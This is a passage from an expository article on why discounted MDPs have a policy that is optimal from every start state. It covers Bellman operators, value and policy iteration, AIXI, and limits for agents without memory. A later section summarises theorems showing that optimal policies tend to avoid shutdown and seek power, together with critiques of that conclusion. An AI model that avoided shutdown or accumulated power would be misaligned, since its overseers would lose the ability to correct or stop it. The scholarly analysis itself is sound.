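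In every finite MDP with γ below 1, at least one policy has the highest value from every start state. If someone filled in the two columns of values at random, without ties, the same policy would come top in both one time in four. Such agreement would be much less likely in a larger example. With ten rooms and two actions in each, there would be 1,024 policies and ten columns, and the chance of one policy coming top in all ten would be less than 1 in 10²⁷.

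## Why one policy is best from every start state

Suppose one agent starts in B, and another starts in A and reaches B at step 1. Once in B, both have the same choices. The first agent weights its rewards by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, while the second weights the same rewards by 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Every plan from B is therefore worth 0.9 times as much to the second agent. Both agents do better by staying in B forever, which is worth 20 to the first and 18 to the second, than by alternating between the rooms, which is worth 15.79 to the first and 14.21 to the second.

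When an agent reaches a state at step t, its future rewards are worth γ^t times what they would be worth to an agent starting in that state. The rewards it has already collected stay the same whatever it does next, so both agents rank all continuations in the same order. *Infinite horizon MDPs*, a chapter of course notes from 2024, gives the same intuition in terms of time. The system looks the same from step 1 onwards as from step 2 onwards, so a decision rule that is best at one step should also be best at the next.

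A policy with enough memory to record the start state could be best from every start by using one complete plan for runs that begin in A and another for runs that begin in B. Grand-Clément constructs a policy of this kind for problems in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. An ordinary MDP doesn't require separate plans, because the same instruction for each room is best whether the run began in A or B.

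The intuition is not yet a proof, because the best action in A depends on what the agent will do in B, and vice versa. The proof avoids this circularity by looking one step ahead at a time.

### The Bellman operator

Suppose the agent takes one action, moves to the next state and then stops, receiving a final payment that depends on where it has arrived. Let v be the list of payments, with one number v(s) for each state. The payment comes one step later than the reward, so it has weight γ. The Bellman operator T, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns the list of payments into a list of the best expected totals:

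(Tv)(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of reward + γ × expected payment in the next state

In the two-room example this becomes:

(Tv)(A) = the larger of 1 + 0.9v(A) and 0.9v(B)

(Tv)(B) = the larger of 2 + 0.9v(B) and 3 + 0.9v(A)

If the payment is 10 in both rooms, an agent in A gets 10 by staying and 9 by going, and an agent in B gets 11 by staying and 12 by returning. T therefore turns the list (10, 10) into (10, 12).

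This definition relies on the Markov property, because a single number per state is enough only if the rewards and transition probabilities don't depend on how the agent got there. It also requires that the agent can choose its action in A independently of its action in B, which it couldn't do if it couldn't tell the rooms apart. Randomising never raises the total, since an average of several options can't exceed the largest of them.

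The proof needs two properties of T. The first is that T preserves order. If every value in one list is at least as high as the corresponding value in another, the same is true after applying T to both lists. This holds because each total is a reward plus an average of the values, weighted by probabilities, which are never negative.

The other property is that T shrinks the distance between any two lists to at most γ times what it was, where the distance is the largest gap between them in any state. Suppose lists u and v are a distance d apart. Adding d to every entry in v gives a list that is at least as high as u in every state. It also raises the total for every action by γd, because the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. Since T preserves order, Tu is nowhere more than γd above Tv. The same argument with u and v swapped gives the reverse bound, so Tu and Tv are at most γd apart.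 For example, the lists (0, 0) and (10, 10) are 10 apart, and T turns them into (1, 3) and (10, 12), which are 9 apart.

A contraction is a map that multiplies every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1. T is a contraction because γ is below 1. With γ = 1, both the argument and its conclusion fail. In the two-room example, T could leave a list unchanged only if v(A) were at least 1 + v(A), which is impossible for a finite number.

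### A unique fixed point

The Bellman equation is v = Tv. A list that satisfies it is a fixed point of T, meaning that T leaves it unchanged. With such a list of payments, an agent that could stop and collect the payment for its current state would do equally well by taking the best action and then collecting the payment for the next state.

Applying T repeatedly to any starting list leads to a fixed point. If the first application changes no number by more than c, the second changes none by more than γc, the third by more than γ²c, and so on. After n applications, the remaining changes to any one number add up to at most γⁿc/(1 − γ), by the same geometric series that bounds discounted utility. This bound shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the lists converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged.

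T can't have a second fixed point. If two fixed points were a distance d apart, applying T would leave both in place, still d apart. But T brings them to within γd of each other, so d must be 0. This is a case of Banach's fixed-point theorem for contractions.

In the two-room example the fixed point is 18 in A and 20 in B, as the following table confirms.

| Room | Action | Reward now | 0.9 × value of next room | Total |
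|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| A | go | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| B | stay | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| B | return | 3 | 16.2 | 19.2 |

The larger total is 18 in A and 20 in B, so T returns the same list.

### A policy that attains it

Let V* be the fixed point. A policy that chooses, in each state s, an action whose total equals V*(s) is what RL Theory calls greedy with respect to V*. In the two-room example, this policy chooses go in A and stay in B. With finitely many actions there is always a largest total, and any action that attains it will do. The resulting policy is stationary and deterministic, and choosing it didn't require a start state.

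We still have to show that this policy earns V*. Replacing the best action in the definition of T with the policy's action gives another operator, which computes values one step ahead under that policy. For go-stay, it turns a list v into a new list with 0.9v(B) for A and 2 + 0.9v(B) for B. The argument for T also shows that this operator is a contraction with exactly one fixed point.

The value of go-stay is a fixed point of this operator, because the value from any room is the first reward plus 0.9 times the value from the next room. V* is also a fixed point, because go-stay takes the action with the largest total in each room. The operator has only one fixed point, so the two are equal. Go-stay is therefore worth 18 from A and 20 from B, which matches the sums of its rewards.

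### Why no other policy does better

Suppose the agent follows some policy for n steps, then stops and collects V* for the state it has reached. The policy can be any policy, including one that randomises or remembers its whole history. Grand-Clément works back from the end. Just before the last step, the agent is in some state s. Whatever its history, its expected total from there is an average of the totals for the available actions, none of which exceeds V*(s). The agent would therefore do at least as well by skipping the last step and collecting V*(s) immediately.

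The same comparison applies to each earlier step. After n comparisons, the agent collects V* at the start, before taking any action. So the rewards from the n steps, plus the V* collected after them, are worth at most V* of the start state.

As n grows, the weight on the final V* term, γⁿ, shrinks to 0. V* stays within a fixed range because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the weighted term also shrinks to 0. Only the discounted rewards remain, and their expected sum is the policy's value. The greedy policy therefore attains V* from every state, and since no policy has a value above V* from any state, the greedy policy is best from every start state.

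RL Theory instead uses visit frequencies to handle policies with memory. For any policy and start state, some stationary policy has the same value from that state, so it is enough to show that no stationary policy's value exceeds V*. This stationary policy may depend on the start state, but the bound V* is the same list of values for every start state.

Working backwards also shows how much each policy loses. In the two-room example, staying in A for one step and then acting optimally gives 17.2 instead of 18. Returning from B and then acting optimally gives 19.2 instead of 20, so each of these actions loses 0.8. Moving from A to B and staying in B are optimal and lose nothing. Each suboptimal action at step t lowers the value by 0.8γ^t, so a policy's value is V* of the start state minus 0.8 times the discounted frequency of its suboptimal actions.

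| Policy | Frequency of costly actions from A | Value from A | Frequency of costly actions from B | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| go-stay | 0 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| stay-return | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| go-return | 4.74 | 14.21 | 5.26 | 15.79 |

The coin-tossing agent takes a penalized action half the time. Its discounted frequency of penalized actions is 5 from either room, so it loses 4 in discounted utility and has values of 14 and 16 from the two rooms.

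The start state affects how often an agent takes an action with a positive shortfall, but not how large that shortfall is. No shortfall is negative, so a policy can't make up for a loss in one state with a gain in another. Go-stay never takes an action with a positive shortfall, so it loses nothing whichever room the agent starts in.

### Value iteration

Applying T repeatedly is also a practical way to compute V*. This algorithm, called value iteration, usually starts from a list of zeros. The table shows the first three rounds in the two-room example.

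| Round | Stay in A | Go from A | New value of A | Stay in B | Return from B | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 6.23 | 5.43 | 6.23 |

The values after k rounds are the best possible totals for an agent with k steps left. With one step left, it should stay in A and return from B, because there are no later rewards to lose. With two or more steps left, it should go from A and stay in B. This agent's best action depends on the time as well as the room. Time doesn't matter for an agent with no last step, because it always has infinitely many steps left.

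After three rounds both values are still 13.77 too low. The error shrinks by 10% per round and falls below 0.01 after 72 rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, RL Theory shows that the error is at most ε after ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/ln(1/γ) rounds. With ε = 0.01, this is 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99, so a more patient agent needs much more computation.

A programmer can tell when to stop without knowing V*. If a round changes no value by more than c, the values before that round were within c/(1 − γ) of V*. In the example, the third round raises both values by 1.53, so the values after round 2 were at most 15.3 too low, and both were in fact too low by exactly that amount.

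The best policy often appears long before the values are accurate. After round 1 the values are 1 and 3, and the greedy policy for them already goes from A and stays in B. By Grand-Clément's general bound, a policy that is greedy for values within ε of V* loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) from any start. This bound is informative only when the values are fairly accurate. With γ = 0.9 it is 18ε, and the error after round 1 is 17, so it allows a loss of 306, although the actual loss is zero.

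Each round goes through every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and five actions, that makes 50,000 combinations. Comparing all the policies one by one would be infeasible, because there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ stationary deterministic policies.

### Policy improvement

Another algorithm, policy iteration, works with a complete policy. It calculates the policy's value from every state, then looks for actions that would do better if the agent took them once and followed the old policy afterwards. The new policy takes these better actions permanently. For example, stay-stay has a value of 10 from A and 20 from B. Going from A once would give 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is better than 10, so the algorithm changes stay to go in A. Returning from B once would give 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, which is worse than 20, so it keeps stay in B. The result is go-stay, which the algorithm can't improve.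 It also reaches go-stay in one round from stay-return or go-return.

Suppose that using the new policy for one step and then going back to the old one doesn't lower the value from any state. Then using it for two steps, or any larger number, doesn't either, because looking one step ahead preserves the order of values. As the number of steps grows, these values approach the value of using the new policy forever, so that value is at least as high as the old policy's from every start state.

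Each change also raises the value from at least one state, so the algorithm can't return to an earlier policy. Because there are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, the algorithm must stop. When it does, no action in any state improves on the current policy, which means the policy's value satisfies the Bellman equation.

Similar reasoning explains why one policy can be best from every start even when others are unranked. Go-return is better than stay-stay from A but worse from B. If the agent takes each room's action from the policy with the higher value there, it goes in A and stays in B, which is go-stay. In general, a policy combined this way is at least as good as both originals from every start. Following the combined policy for one step, then the better original from wherever the agent lands, is at least as good as following the better original from the outset. Taking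 more steps of the combined policy before switching to an original never lowers the total either.

In problems with several competing goals, the ideal point is the list of the best achievable scores on each goal taken separately, and usually no option achieves all of them at once. RL Theory points out that if the value from each start state counts as a separate goal, the theorem guarantees that some policy reaches the ideal point.

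Comparing values from every state can make the search for the best policy easier. Grand-Clément shows that if a stationary policy isn't uniformly optimal, changing its action in some single state raises the value from that state and doesn't lower it from any other. If only one start state counts, there may be no single change that helps. In his example, the agent earns a reward only if it takes the right action in two states in a row, and its current policy is wrong in both. Correcting either action alone leaves the value from the first state at zero. But correcting the second action raises the value from the second state, so an algorithm that compares values from all the states can correct one action at a time.

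### One linear programme for every start

Optimising visit frequencies takes a separate linear programme for each start, but a single one is enough for the values. It looks for the smallest v(A) and v(B) that satisfy four conditions, one for each action:

v(A) ≥ 1 + 0.9v(A)

v(A) ≥ 0.9v(B)

v(B) ≥ 2 + 0.9v(B)

v(B) ≥ 3 + 0.9v(A)

The condition for staying in B requires v(B) to be at least 20. The condition for going from A then requires v(A) to be at least 18. Setting v(A) = 18 and v(B) = 20 satisfies all four conditions, so it gives the lowest possible number for both rooms at once.

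This works in every finite MDP with γ below 1. The conditions require that v ≥ Tv in every state. Since T preserves order, applying it repeatedly gives v ≥ Tv ≥ T²v ≥ …, and this sequence converges to V*. Any list that satisfies the conditions is therefore at least as high as V* in every state, and V* itself satisfies them.

The programme for values and the programme for visit frequencies are duals, so they have the same optimal value for any given start. Changing the start alters the constraints on the frequencies. In the programme for values, it alters only the weight on each state in the total being minimised, and V* is a solution whatever these weights are.

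Grand-Clément recommends giving every state a positive weight. If only the start state has positive weight, the solution may set the values of other states too high, and a policy that is greedy with respect to those values may perform poorly even from the start state.

### The history of the theorem

Shapley proved a two-player version of the result first, in 1953. He defined stochastic games, in which the players' choices affect both their immediate payoffs and the next state. In his games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and there is a chance of stopping at every step instead of a discount factor. He proved that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. An MDP is the special case in which one player has no choices. Shapley's players may have to randomise so that their opponent can't predict them, but an agent in an MDP has no opponent and can use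 a deterministic policy.

Bellman's book *Dynamic Programming* (1957) turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. His principle of optimality states that, whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that follows. The Bellman equation expresses this principle as a condition on values. Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) added policy iteration. That same year, as Grand-Clément notes, d'Epenoux introduced the linear programmes for discounted problems.

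In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell treated the finite case rigorously and showed that some stationary policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. In the two-room example, go-stay is optimal for every γ from 0.5 up to but not including 1. His *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965) extended the theory to general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones.

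Blackwell's 1962 paper used a discount factor, and Shapley's stopping probability had the same effect in 1953, so *Infinite horizon MDPs* is wrong to credit the 1965 paper with the idea of discounting in MDPs.

Eric Denardo's *Contraction Mappings in the Theory Underlying Dynamic Programming* (1967) showed that much of the theory can be proved for any model whose operators preserve order and shrink distances. Grand-Clément still uses these two properties to prove that value and policy iteration converge, with the added condition that some policy attains the maximum in every state.

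In *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025) verified the proof with Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step. Their version follows two chapters of Puterman's textbook on MDPs and compares the best policy with all history-dependent and randomised ones. It also extends the proof from finite state sets to countably infinite ones, whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

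### Infinitely many states or actions

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. For example, an agent might choose any positive whole number n at each step and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n. If it always stays in the same state and γ = 0.9, it can achieve a value as close to 10 as it likes, but never 10 itself.

The Bellman equation still has a solution if T uses the least upper bound of the totals, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, instead of the largest total. In this example the solution is 10, but no action attains it. The agent can choose an action that falls only slightly short. If it always chooses n = 1,000, it loses 0.001 per step, or 0.01 in total, so its value is 9.99.

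The same method works with more than one state. To lose at most ε overall, in each state the agent chooses an action whose total is within ε(1 − γ) of the least upper bound. The losses at successive steps then add up to at most ε from any start state, so the policy is ε-optimal. For countably many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that a stationary deterministic ε-optimal policy exists for every positive ε. If each state has finitely many actions, they prove that some stationary deterministic policy is exactly optimal from every state.

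A best action also exists in many problems with a continuous range of actions. With finitely many states, it is enough for each set of actions to be compact and for the rewards and transition probabilities to vary continuously with the action. A compact set contains all its limits. The set of whole numbers in the example becomes compact if the modeller adds their limit as an action with a reward of 1, and that action is then the best.

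The Bellman equation can also have false solutions when there are infinitely many states. In an example from *Infinite horizon MDPs*, the state is a non-negative number s, the agent has only one action, every reward is 0, and the next state is s/γ. The value of every state is 0 because every reward is 0. But the Bellman equation is v(s) = γv(s/γ), and v(s) = s satisfies it too. With γ = 0.9, state 9 leads to state 10, and 0.9 × v(10) = 9 = v(9).

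This false solution grows without limit as s grows, which shows why the proof needs bounded values. An agent that starts at 9 and collects v(s) after n steps receives 9/0.9ⁿ, whose discounted value is always 9. The proof needs this final term to shrink to zero as n grows, so that only the rewards remain, and here it doesn't. If the rewards are bounded, exactly one bounded solution exists, and it is the true one.

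Continuous states bring a further difficulty, because the agent has to average values over a continuum of possible next states. The value function must be measurable, meaning regular enough for this average to be well defined. The policy must be measurable too, or the probabilities of future states may not be well defined. In a finite or countable MDP, every function is measurable.

*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2024) gives an example in which the problem comes from T itself. The state and the action are both numbers from 0 to 1, and the reward is 1 if the pair lies in a certain region of the square and 0 otherwise. The region is a Borel set, meaning that one can build it from rectangles by a standard procedure. But the set of states from which a reward of 1 is available, which is the region's shadow on one side of the square, need not be Borel. Applying T once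 to a list of zeros then gives a function that is not Borel measurable.

One remedy is to allow a wider class of measurable functions. Another is to assume compact sets of actions and enough continuity, which keeps the functions within the original class. Light covers both with two conditions on T. T must map some suitable class of bounded measurable functions into itself, and for each function in that class, some measurable rule must pick a best action in every state. The value function is then the only solution of the Bellman equation in that class, and the proof is much the same as in the finite case. These conditions matter in practice because standard models of inventories, prices and household savings have continuous states.

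## What still depends on where the agent begins

The same policy can be best from every start state and still be worth more from some than from others. In the two-room example, go-stay is worth 18 from A and 20 from B. An agent following it from A visits both rooms, while one starting in B never enters A. If a modeller added a cellar with no exit and no rewards, some policy would still be best from all three rooms, but its value from the cellar would be 0.

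The ranking of the other policies also depends on the start state. Stay-stay ties with stay-return for last place when the agent starts in A, but ties with go-stay for first place when it starts in B. The theorem guarantees only that some policy ranks first from both states.

### Several policies can share first place

An MDP may have several optimal policies, so Grand-Clément calls the common phrase "the optimal policy" improper. Only the list of optimal values V* is unique, and all uniformly optimal policies share it.

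Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 in the two rooms makes every action a best action. Staying in B forever is then worth 2/0.5 = 4. In A, going to B is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and staying in A forever is also worth 1/0.5 = 2. In B, returning to A is worth 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, the same as staying. Every policy is therefore uniformly optimal, including policies that choose at random and policies whose choices depend on the step number.

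### Flaws in rooms the agent never enters

At γ = 0.9 these ties disappear, and go-stay is the only uniformly optimal stationary policy. Stay-stay is still optimal if the agent starts in B, because the agent never uses the policy's poor instruction for A. If the agent starts in A with probability p, stay-stay loses 8p on average, so it is suboptimal for any positive p.

The same reasoning applies to any finite MDP. A policy's average loss is the sum of its losses from each state, each weighted by the probability of starting there. No loss can be negative, so the average is zero only if the loss is zero from every state with a positive starting probability. If every state has a positive starting probability, a policy that is optimal for the start distribution is therefore uniformly optimal.

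Independence from the start state holds only for policies that are exactly optimal. If the agent has a 1% chance of starting in A, stay-stay loses an average of 0.08 out of a possible 19.98, or 0.4%. When the agent does start in A, the policy loses 8 out of 18, or 44%. In general, a policy with an average loss of ε may lose as much as ε/p from a state with starting probability p.

If the start distribution covers every state, a policy that is optimal for it is optimal from every state, but a narrower distribution is sometimes enough. An agent that starts in A has to go to B to do well, so a poor action in B lowers its value from A. Go-stay is therefore the only stationary policy that is optimal from A, and it is also optimal from B. A stationary policy that is optimal from some start state must choose best actions in every state it can reach from there, and it may do anything elsewhere.

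One limit of Grand-Clément's comparison of uniform optimality with subgame-perfect equilibrium is that nobody in an MDP reacts to the agent's plans, whereas players in a game can react to each other's. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door, and the threat keeps the rival away. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if the rival did open, the shopkeeper would do better to share the market, so a subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out the threat.

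The comparison also requires the policy to be stationary. Suppose an agent follows go-stay, except that if it ever returns from B to A, it stays in A forever. Its policy is optimal from both rooms because it never returns. But if something made it return once, it would then collect 10 instead of 18. A stationary policy that is optimal from both rooms can't have this flaw, because it prescribes the same action in A whether the agent starts there or returns there.

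### Two optimal policies with a bad mixture

Unused instructions cause problems when someone combines policies. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent turns left or right at a fork and reaches a left or right junction, where it must turn again. At the left junction, turning left leads to a good place with a reward of 1 per step forever, and turning right leads to a bad place with no reward. At the right junction, turning right leads to the good place and turning left leads to the bad one.

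An agent that always turns left reaches the good place, and so does an agent that always turns right. With γ = 0.9, both policies are worth 8.1 from the fork, the most any policy can achieve. If a designer averages the two policies, so that the agent turns left or right with equal probability everywhere, the agent reaches the bad place half the time and the value from the fork falls to 4.05. The value falls because each original policy has a wrong instruction for the junction it never visits, and the averaged policy can reach either junction.

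A set of policies is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. The example shows that the stationary policies that are optimal for one start need not form a convex set, whereas the stationary uniformly optimal policies always do. In the example, the uniformly optimal policies turn left at the left junction and right at the right junction, with any probabilities at the fork. In general, such a policy can assign any probabilities to the best actions in each state, so averaging two of them never introduces an action that isn't among the best. Grand-Clément cites this convexity as a reason uniform optimality is often much simpler to work with.

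### A linear programme that covers too few states

The linear programme for values minimises a weighted total of v(A) and v(B), subject to one condition for each action. If the weights were the starting probabilities and the agent started in B, the programme would minimise v(B) alone.

The lowest possible v(B) is still 20, but v(A) can be anything from 18 to 17/0.9, or about 18.89, where the upper limit comes from the condition for returning from B, v(B) ≥ 3 + 0.9v(A). At that limit, staying and returning both appear to give 20 in B, and staying and going both appear to give 18 in A. A programmer who reads a greedy policy off these values may end up with stay-return. Its value from B is only 12, even though the programme was solved for a start in B and found the correct value of 20.

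Grand-Clément shows the same failure with γ = 0.5. His agent can choose a safe option worth 0.5 or move to a state where it has to gamble. The gambling state is worth 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.25 at the start. If the programme gives weight only to the start state, it can assign the gambling state a value of 1. The two options then look equally good, and a greedy policy that picks the gamble earns half of what it could.

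Giving both rooms a positive weight removes the problem, because any excess in v(A) then raises the total. The programme for visit frequencies also avoids it. For a start in B, its solution has a frequency of 10 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. The resulting policy is optimal for that start, but the solution does not determine what to do in A.

### When the state is the whole history

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. It begins with some degree of belief in every computable environment, updates these beliefs as it gains experience, and chooses actions to maximise expected discounted reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that AIXI's optimal policies are not computable, so no computer can run it exactly.

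AIXI's environments need not have the Markov property, so its choices may depend on everything that has happened. Its state is in effect the whole history of actions and percepts (observations with their rewards), so no state ever recurs. Every policy then counts as stationary, which makes the theorem's result that an agent can do without memory trivial. The theorem still implies that a single policy is best after every history.

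Leike and Hutter (2015) define an optimal policy this way in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They note that such a policy exists for every environment they consider, given bounded rewards, finitely many actions and percepts, and discount weights with a finite sum. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* instead defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest value from the empty history. He also gives a formula that finds this policy's next action after the actual history by alternating between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts.

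These definitions differ in the same way that uniform optimality differs from optimality for one start state. A history is consistent with a deterministic policy if the policy would have chosen every action in it. With two actions available at each step, only one in 1,024 of the conceivable ten-step histories is consistent with a given policy. The value from the empty history depends only on consistent histories, while Leike and Hutter's definition also covers the inconsistent ones.

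To act best after the other histories, the agent needs to know what would follow actions that it never takes. Ordinary conditional probability can't provide this if the model treats the agent's actions as random events. For an agent that follows go-stay, staying in A has probability 0, so the probability that it is in A at the next step, given that it stays, would be 0 divided by 0. The transition table for the two rooms avoids this problem because it gives the result of each action whether or not the agent takes it.

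Like the transition table, an environment in AIXI takes actions as input and returns probabilities for percepts. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that it is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Earlier percepts can't depend on later actions, so the agent can calculate the probability of its next percept one step at a time. It divides the probability of all the percepts including the next one by the probability of the percepts so far, given the same actions.

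This calculation still fails if the percepts so far were impossible given the actions. That never happens for AIXI, because at least one computable environment produces any given finite sequence of percepts, and AIXI gives every computable environment nonzero weight.

A probability can be defined for every history without being accurate. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. They show how badly this can go with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such a prior can give a large initial weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, it never sees evidence against this environment.

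In one version of the construction, this environment keeps a weight of about 99%. If values range from 0 to 1, deviating from the chosen policy then has an expected value of less than 0.01, so AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. If AIXI deviated and received a positive reward, it would rule out this environment. AIXI's own policy specifies good actions for that history, but following it never produces that history.

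All policies can also tie for optimal. Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which percepts don't depend on actions for a fixed number of steps, so every policy is optimal for an agent that cares only about those steps. More generally, AIXI is optimal for its own mixture of environments, but not necessarily in each of them. Hutter shows that the best value for a mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values in the separate environments. The two are equal when the agent can see its start state, but they can differ for AIXI because it can't see which environment it is in.

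### Counting the options open from a state

Some claims about optimal policies do depend on the start state. One example comes from the debate on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would have reasons to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues prove a version of this hypothesis for finite MDPs.

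Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and an agent at a start state can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to the state Off, where the agent remains forever. Carrying on leads to a hall, where it can stay forever or leave for a garden and remain there. An option at a state is the set of visit frequencies that a stationary deterministic policy produces from there. The agent has one option in Off, two in the hall and three at the start.

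The paper defines a state's power as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent would do from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change it. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a reward per step. If the rewards for Off, the hall and the garden are 1, 2 and 3 in random order, Off has a power of 2, the average reward. The hall has a power of about 2.67, because the agent there can choose the better of two places.

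The table shows the best choices for all six orders, with γ = 0.9. It omits the reward for the start state, which the agent collects once whatever it does.

| Reward in Off | Reward in hall | Reward in garden | Best action at the start | Best action in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | carry on | leave |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | carry on | stay |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | carry on | leave |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | carry on | stay |
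| 3 | 1 | 2 | shut down | leave |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shut down | stay |

Carrying on is best in four of the six cases. The theorem generalises this to any reward function and any γ, provided that the environment meets two conditions. The first is a symmetry in which swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option that follows one action into an option that follows the other. In the example, swapping Off and the hall turns "remain in Off" into "stay in the hall". The second is that the agent can reach the states each action leads to only by taking that action at the start.

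The proof uses the same swap. If shutting down is strictly better, the reward in Off must be higher than in the hall, because the agent could have stayed in the hall forever. Exchanging these two rewards makes carrying on strictly better. Each arrangement that favours shutting down therefore has its own counterpart that favours carrying on, so at most half of the arrangements favour shutting down. In the example with γ = 0.1, exactly half the arrangements do, three of six, because the garden is too far off to matter much.

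Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that maximise average reward, which applies to many more environments. It counts only the long-run patterns of behaviour the agent can settle into and ignores how long it takes to reach them. In the game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays in a "game over" state forever, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death.

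### Why the two results agree

The tendency depends on the state from which one counts the options, which may seem to conflict with uniform optimality. In the example, carrying on is best in four of the six cases at the start. In the hall, staying and leaving are each best in three, and in Off the agent has no choice to make.

Each row of the table fixes a reward function, and the two actions in that row form a single policy that is best from every state. Uniform optimality means that such a policy exists for each row, while the power-seeking theorem is about how many rows have a given action in one column. Starting the agent in the hall changes which column matters for its next choice but leaves every row unchanged. The theorem relies on uniform optimality, since Turner and colleagues define the set of optimal policies for a reward function without naming a start state.

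### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which, when rewards are random between 0 and 1, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. Power depends on the average of the best achievable values, so a few large gains can raise it even if another route is optimal for most reward functions.

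The paper also acknowledges that its theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal and many real tasks are only partly observable. Irregular randomness can also break the symmetry the theorems require. The claim that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture, and the paper says its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

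*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing their parameters.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but questions what follows from it. He argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown is much weaker than a tendency to disempower humanity. He also objects that counting rearranged rewards is little help in predicting how an actual agent will behave, because the agent maximises its own rewards, not a rearranged version of them. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

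Thorstad's most striking objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the example above, three such states would be enough for the options in Dreamland to include a copy of those in the hall and the garden, and the theorem would then favour entering Dreamland over carrying on. If real agents would behave this way, designers would have an easy remedy. If they wouldn't, because they would see all the dream states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents value, including in the case of ordinary shutdown. The objection does not refute the theorem, but it shows how much the count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states.

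*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some important truth in instrumental convergence and formalises it without relying on MDPs. It concludes that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict how future agents behave if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

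## Agents that cannot carry out the best policy

Under go-stay, the agent changes rooms in A and stays put in B, so it must be able to tell the rooms apart. If the rooms look the same and the agent has no memory, it can choose only a single probability m of changing rooms, which applies in both.

### One probability for both rooms

On average this agent earns 1 − m per step in A, where only staying pays, and 2(1 − m) + 3m = 2 + m in B. Its values satisfy:

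V(A) = 1 − m + 0.9[(1 − m)V(A) + mV(B)]

V(B) = 2 + m + 0.9[(1 − m)V(B) + mV(A)]

Adding the two equations gives V(A) + V(B) = 3 + 0.9[V(A) + V(B)], so the values always add up to 30. Subtracting the first from the second gives V(B) − V(A) = (10 + 20m)/(1 + 18m). Each value is 15 minus or plus half of this gap:

V(A) = (10 + 260m)/(1 + 18m)

V(B) = (20 + 280m)/(1 + 18m)

| m | Value from A | Value from B |
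|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 12.86 | 17.14 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 14.21 | 15.79 |

As m rises, the value from A rises and the value from B falls by the same amount, so the best m is 1 if the agent starts in A and 0 if it starts in B. If the agent starts in A with probability p, its expected value is 15 plus (1 − 2p) times half the gap, and the gap shrinks as m grows. The best m is therefore 0 when p is below 1/2 and 1 when p is above 1/2. When p is 1/2, every m gives an expected value of 15.

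No policy that this agent can follow is best from both rooms, even when the start distribution covers both. With p = 0.6, the best choice is m = 1, although m = 0 would be worth 4.21 more from B. Grand-Clément's result that full coverage makes an optimal policy uniformly optimal applies only when the agent can use any policy.

The proof of the theorem breaks down for the forgetful agent at the Bellman operator, which picks the best action in each state separately. This agent can't do that, because its instruction for A is also its instruction for B. The theorem still holds when an agent's limits apply to each state separately. Suppose an agent can tell the rooms apart but one time in ten takes the action it didn't intend. Aiming to go when in A and stay when in B is still best from both rooms, with values of 17.2 from A and 19.2 from B.

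### Partial observation

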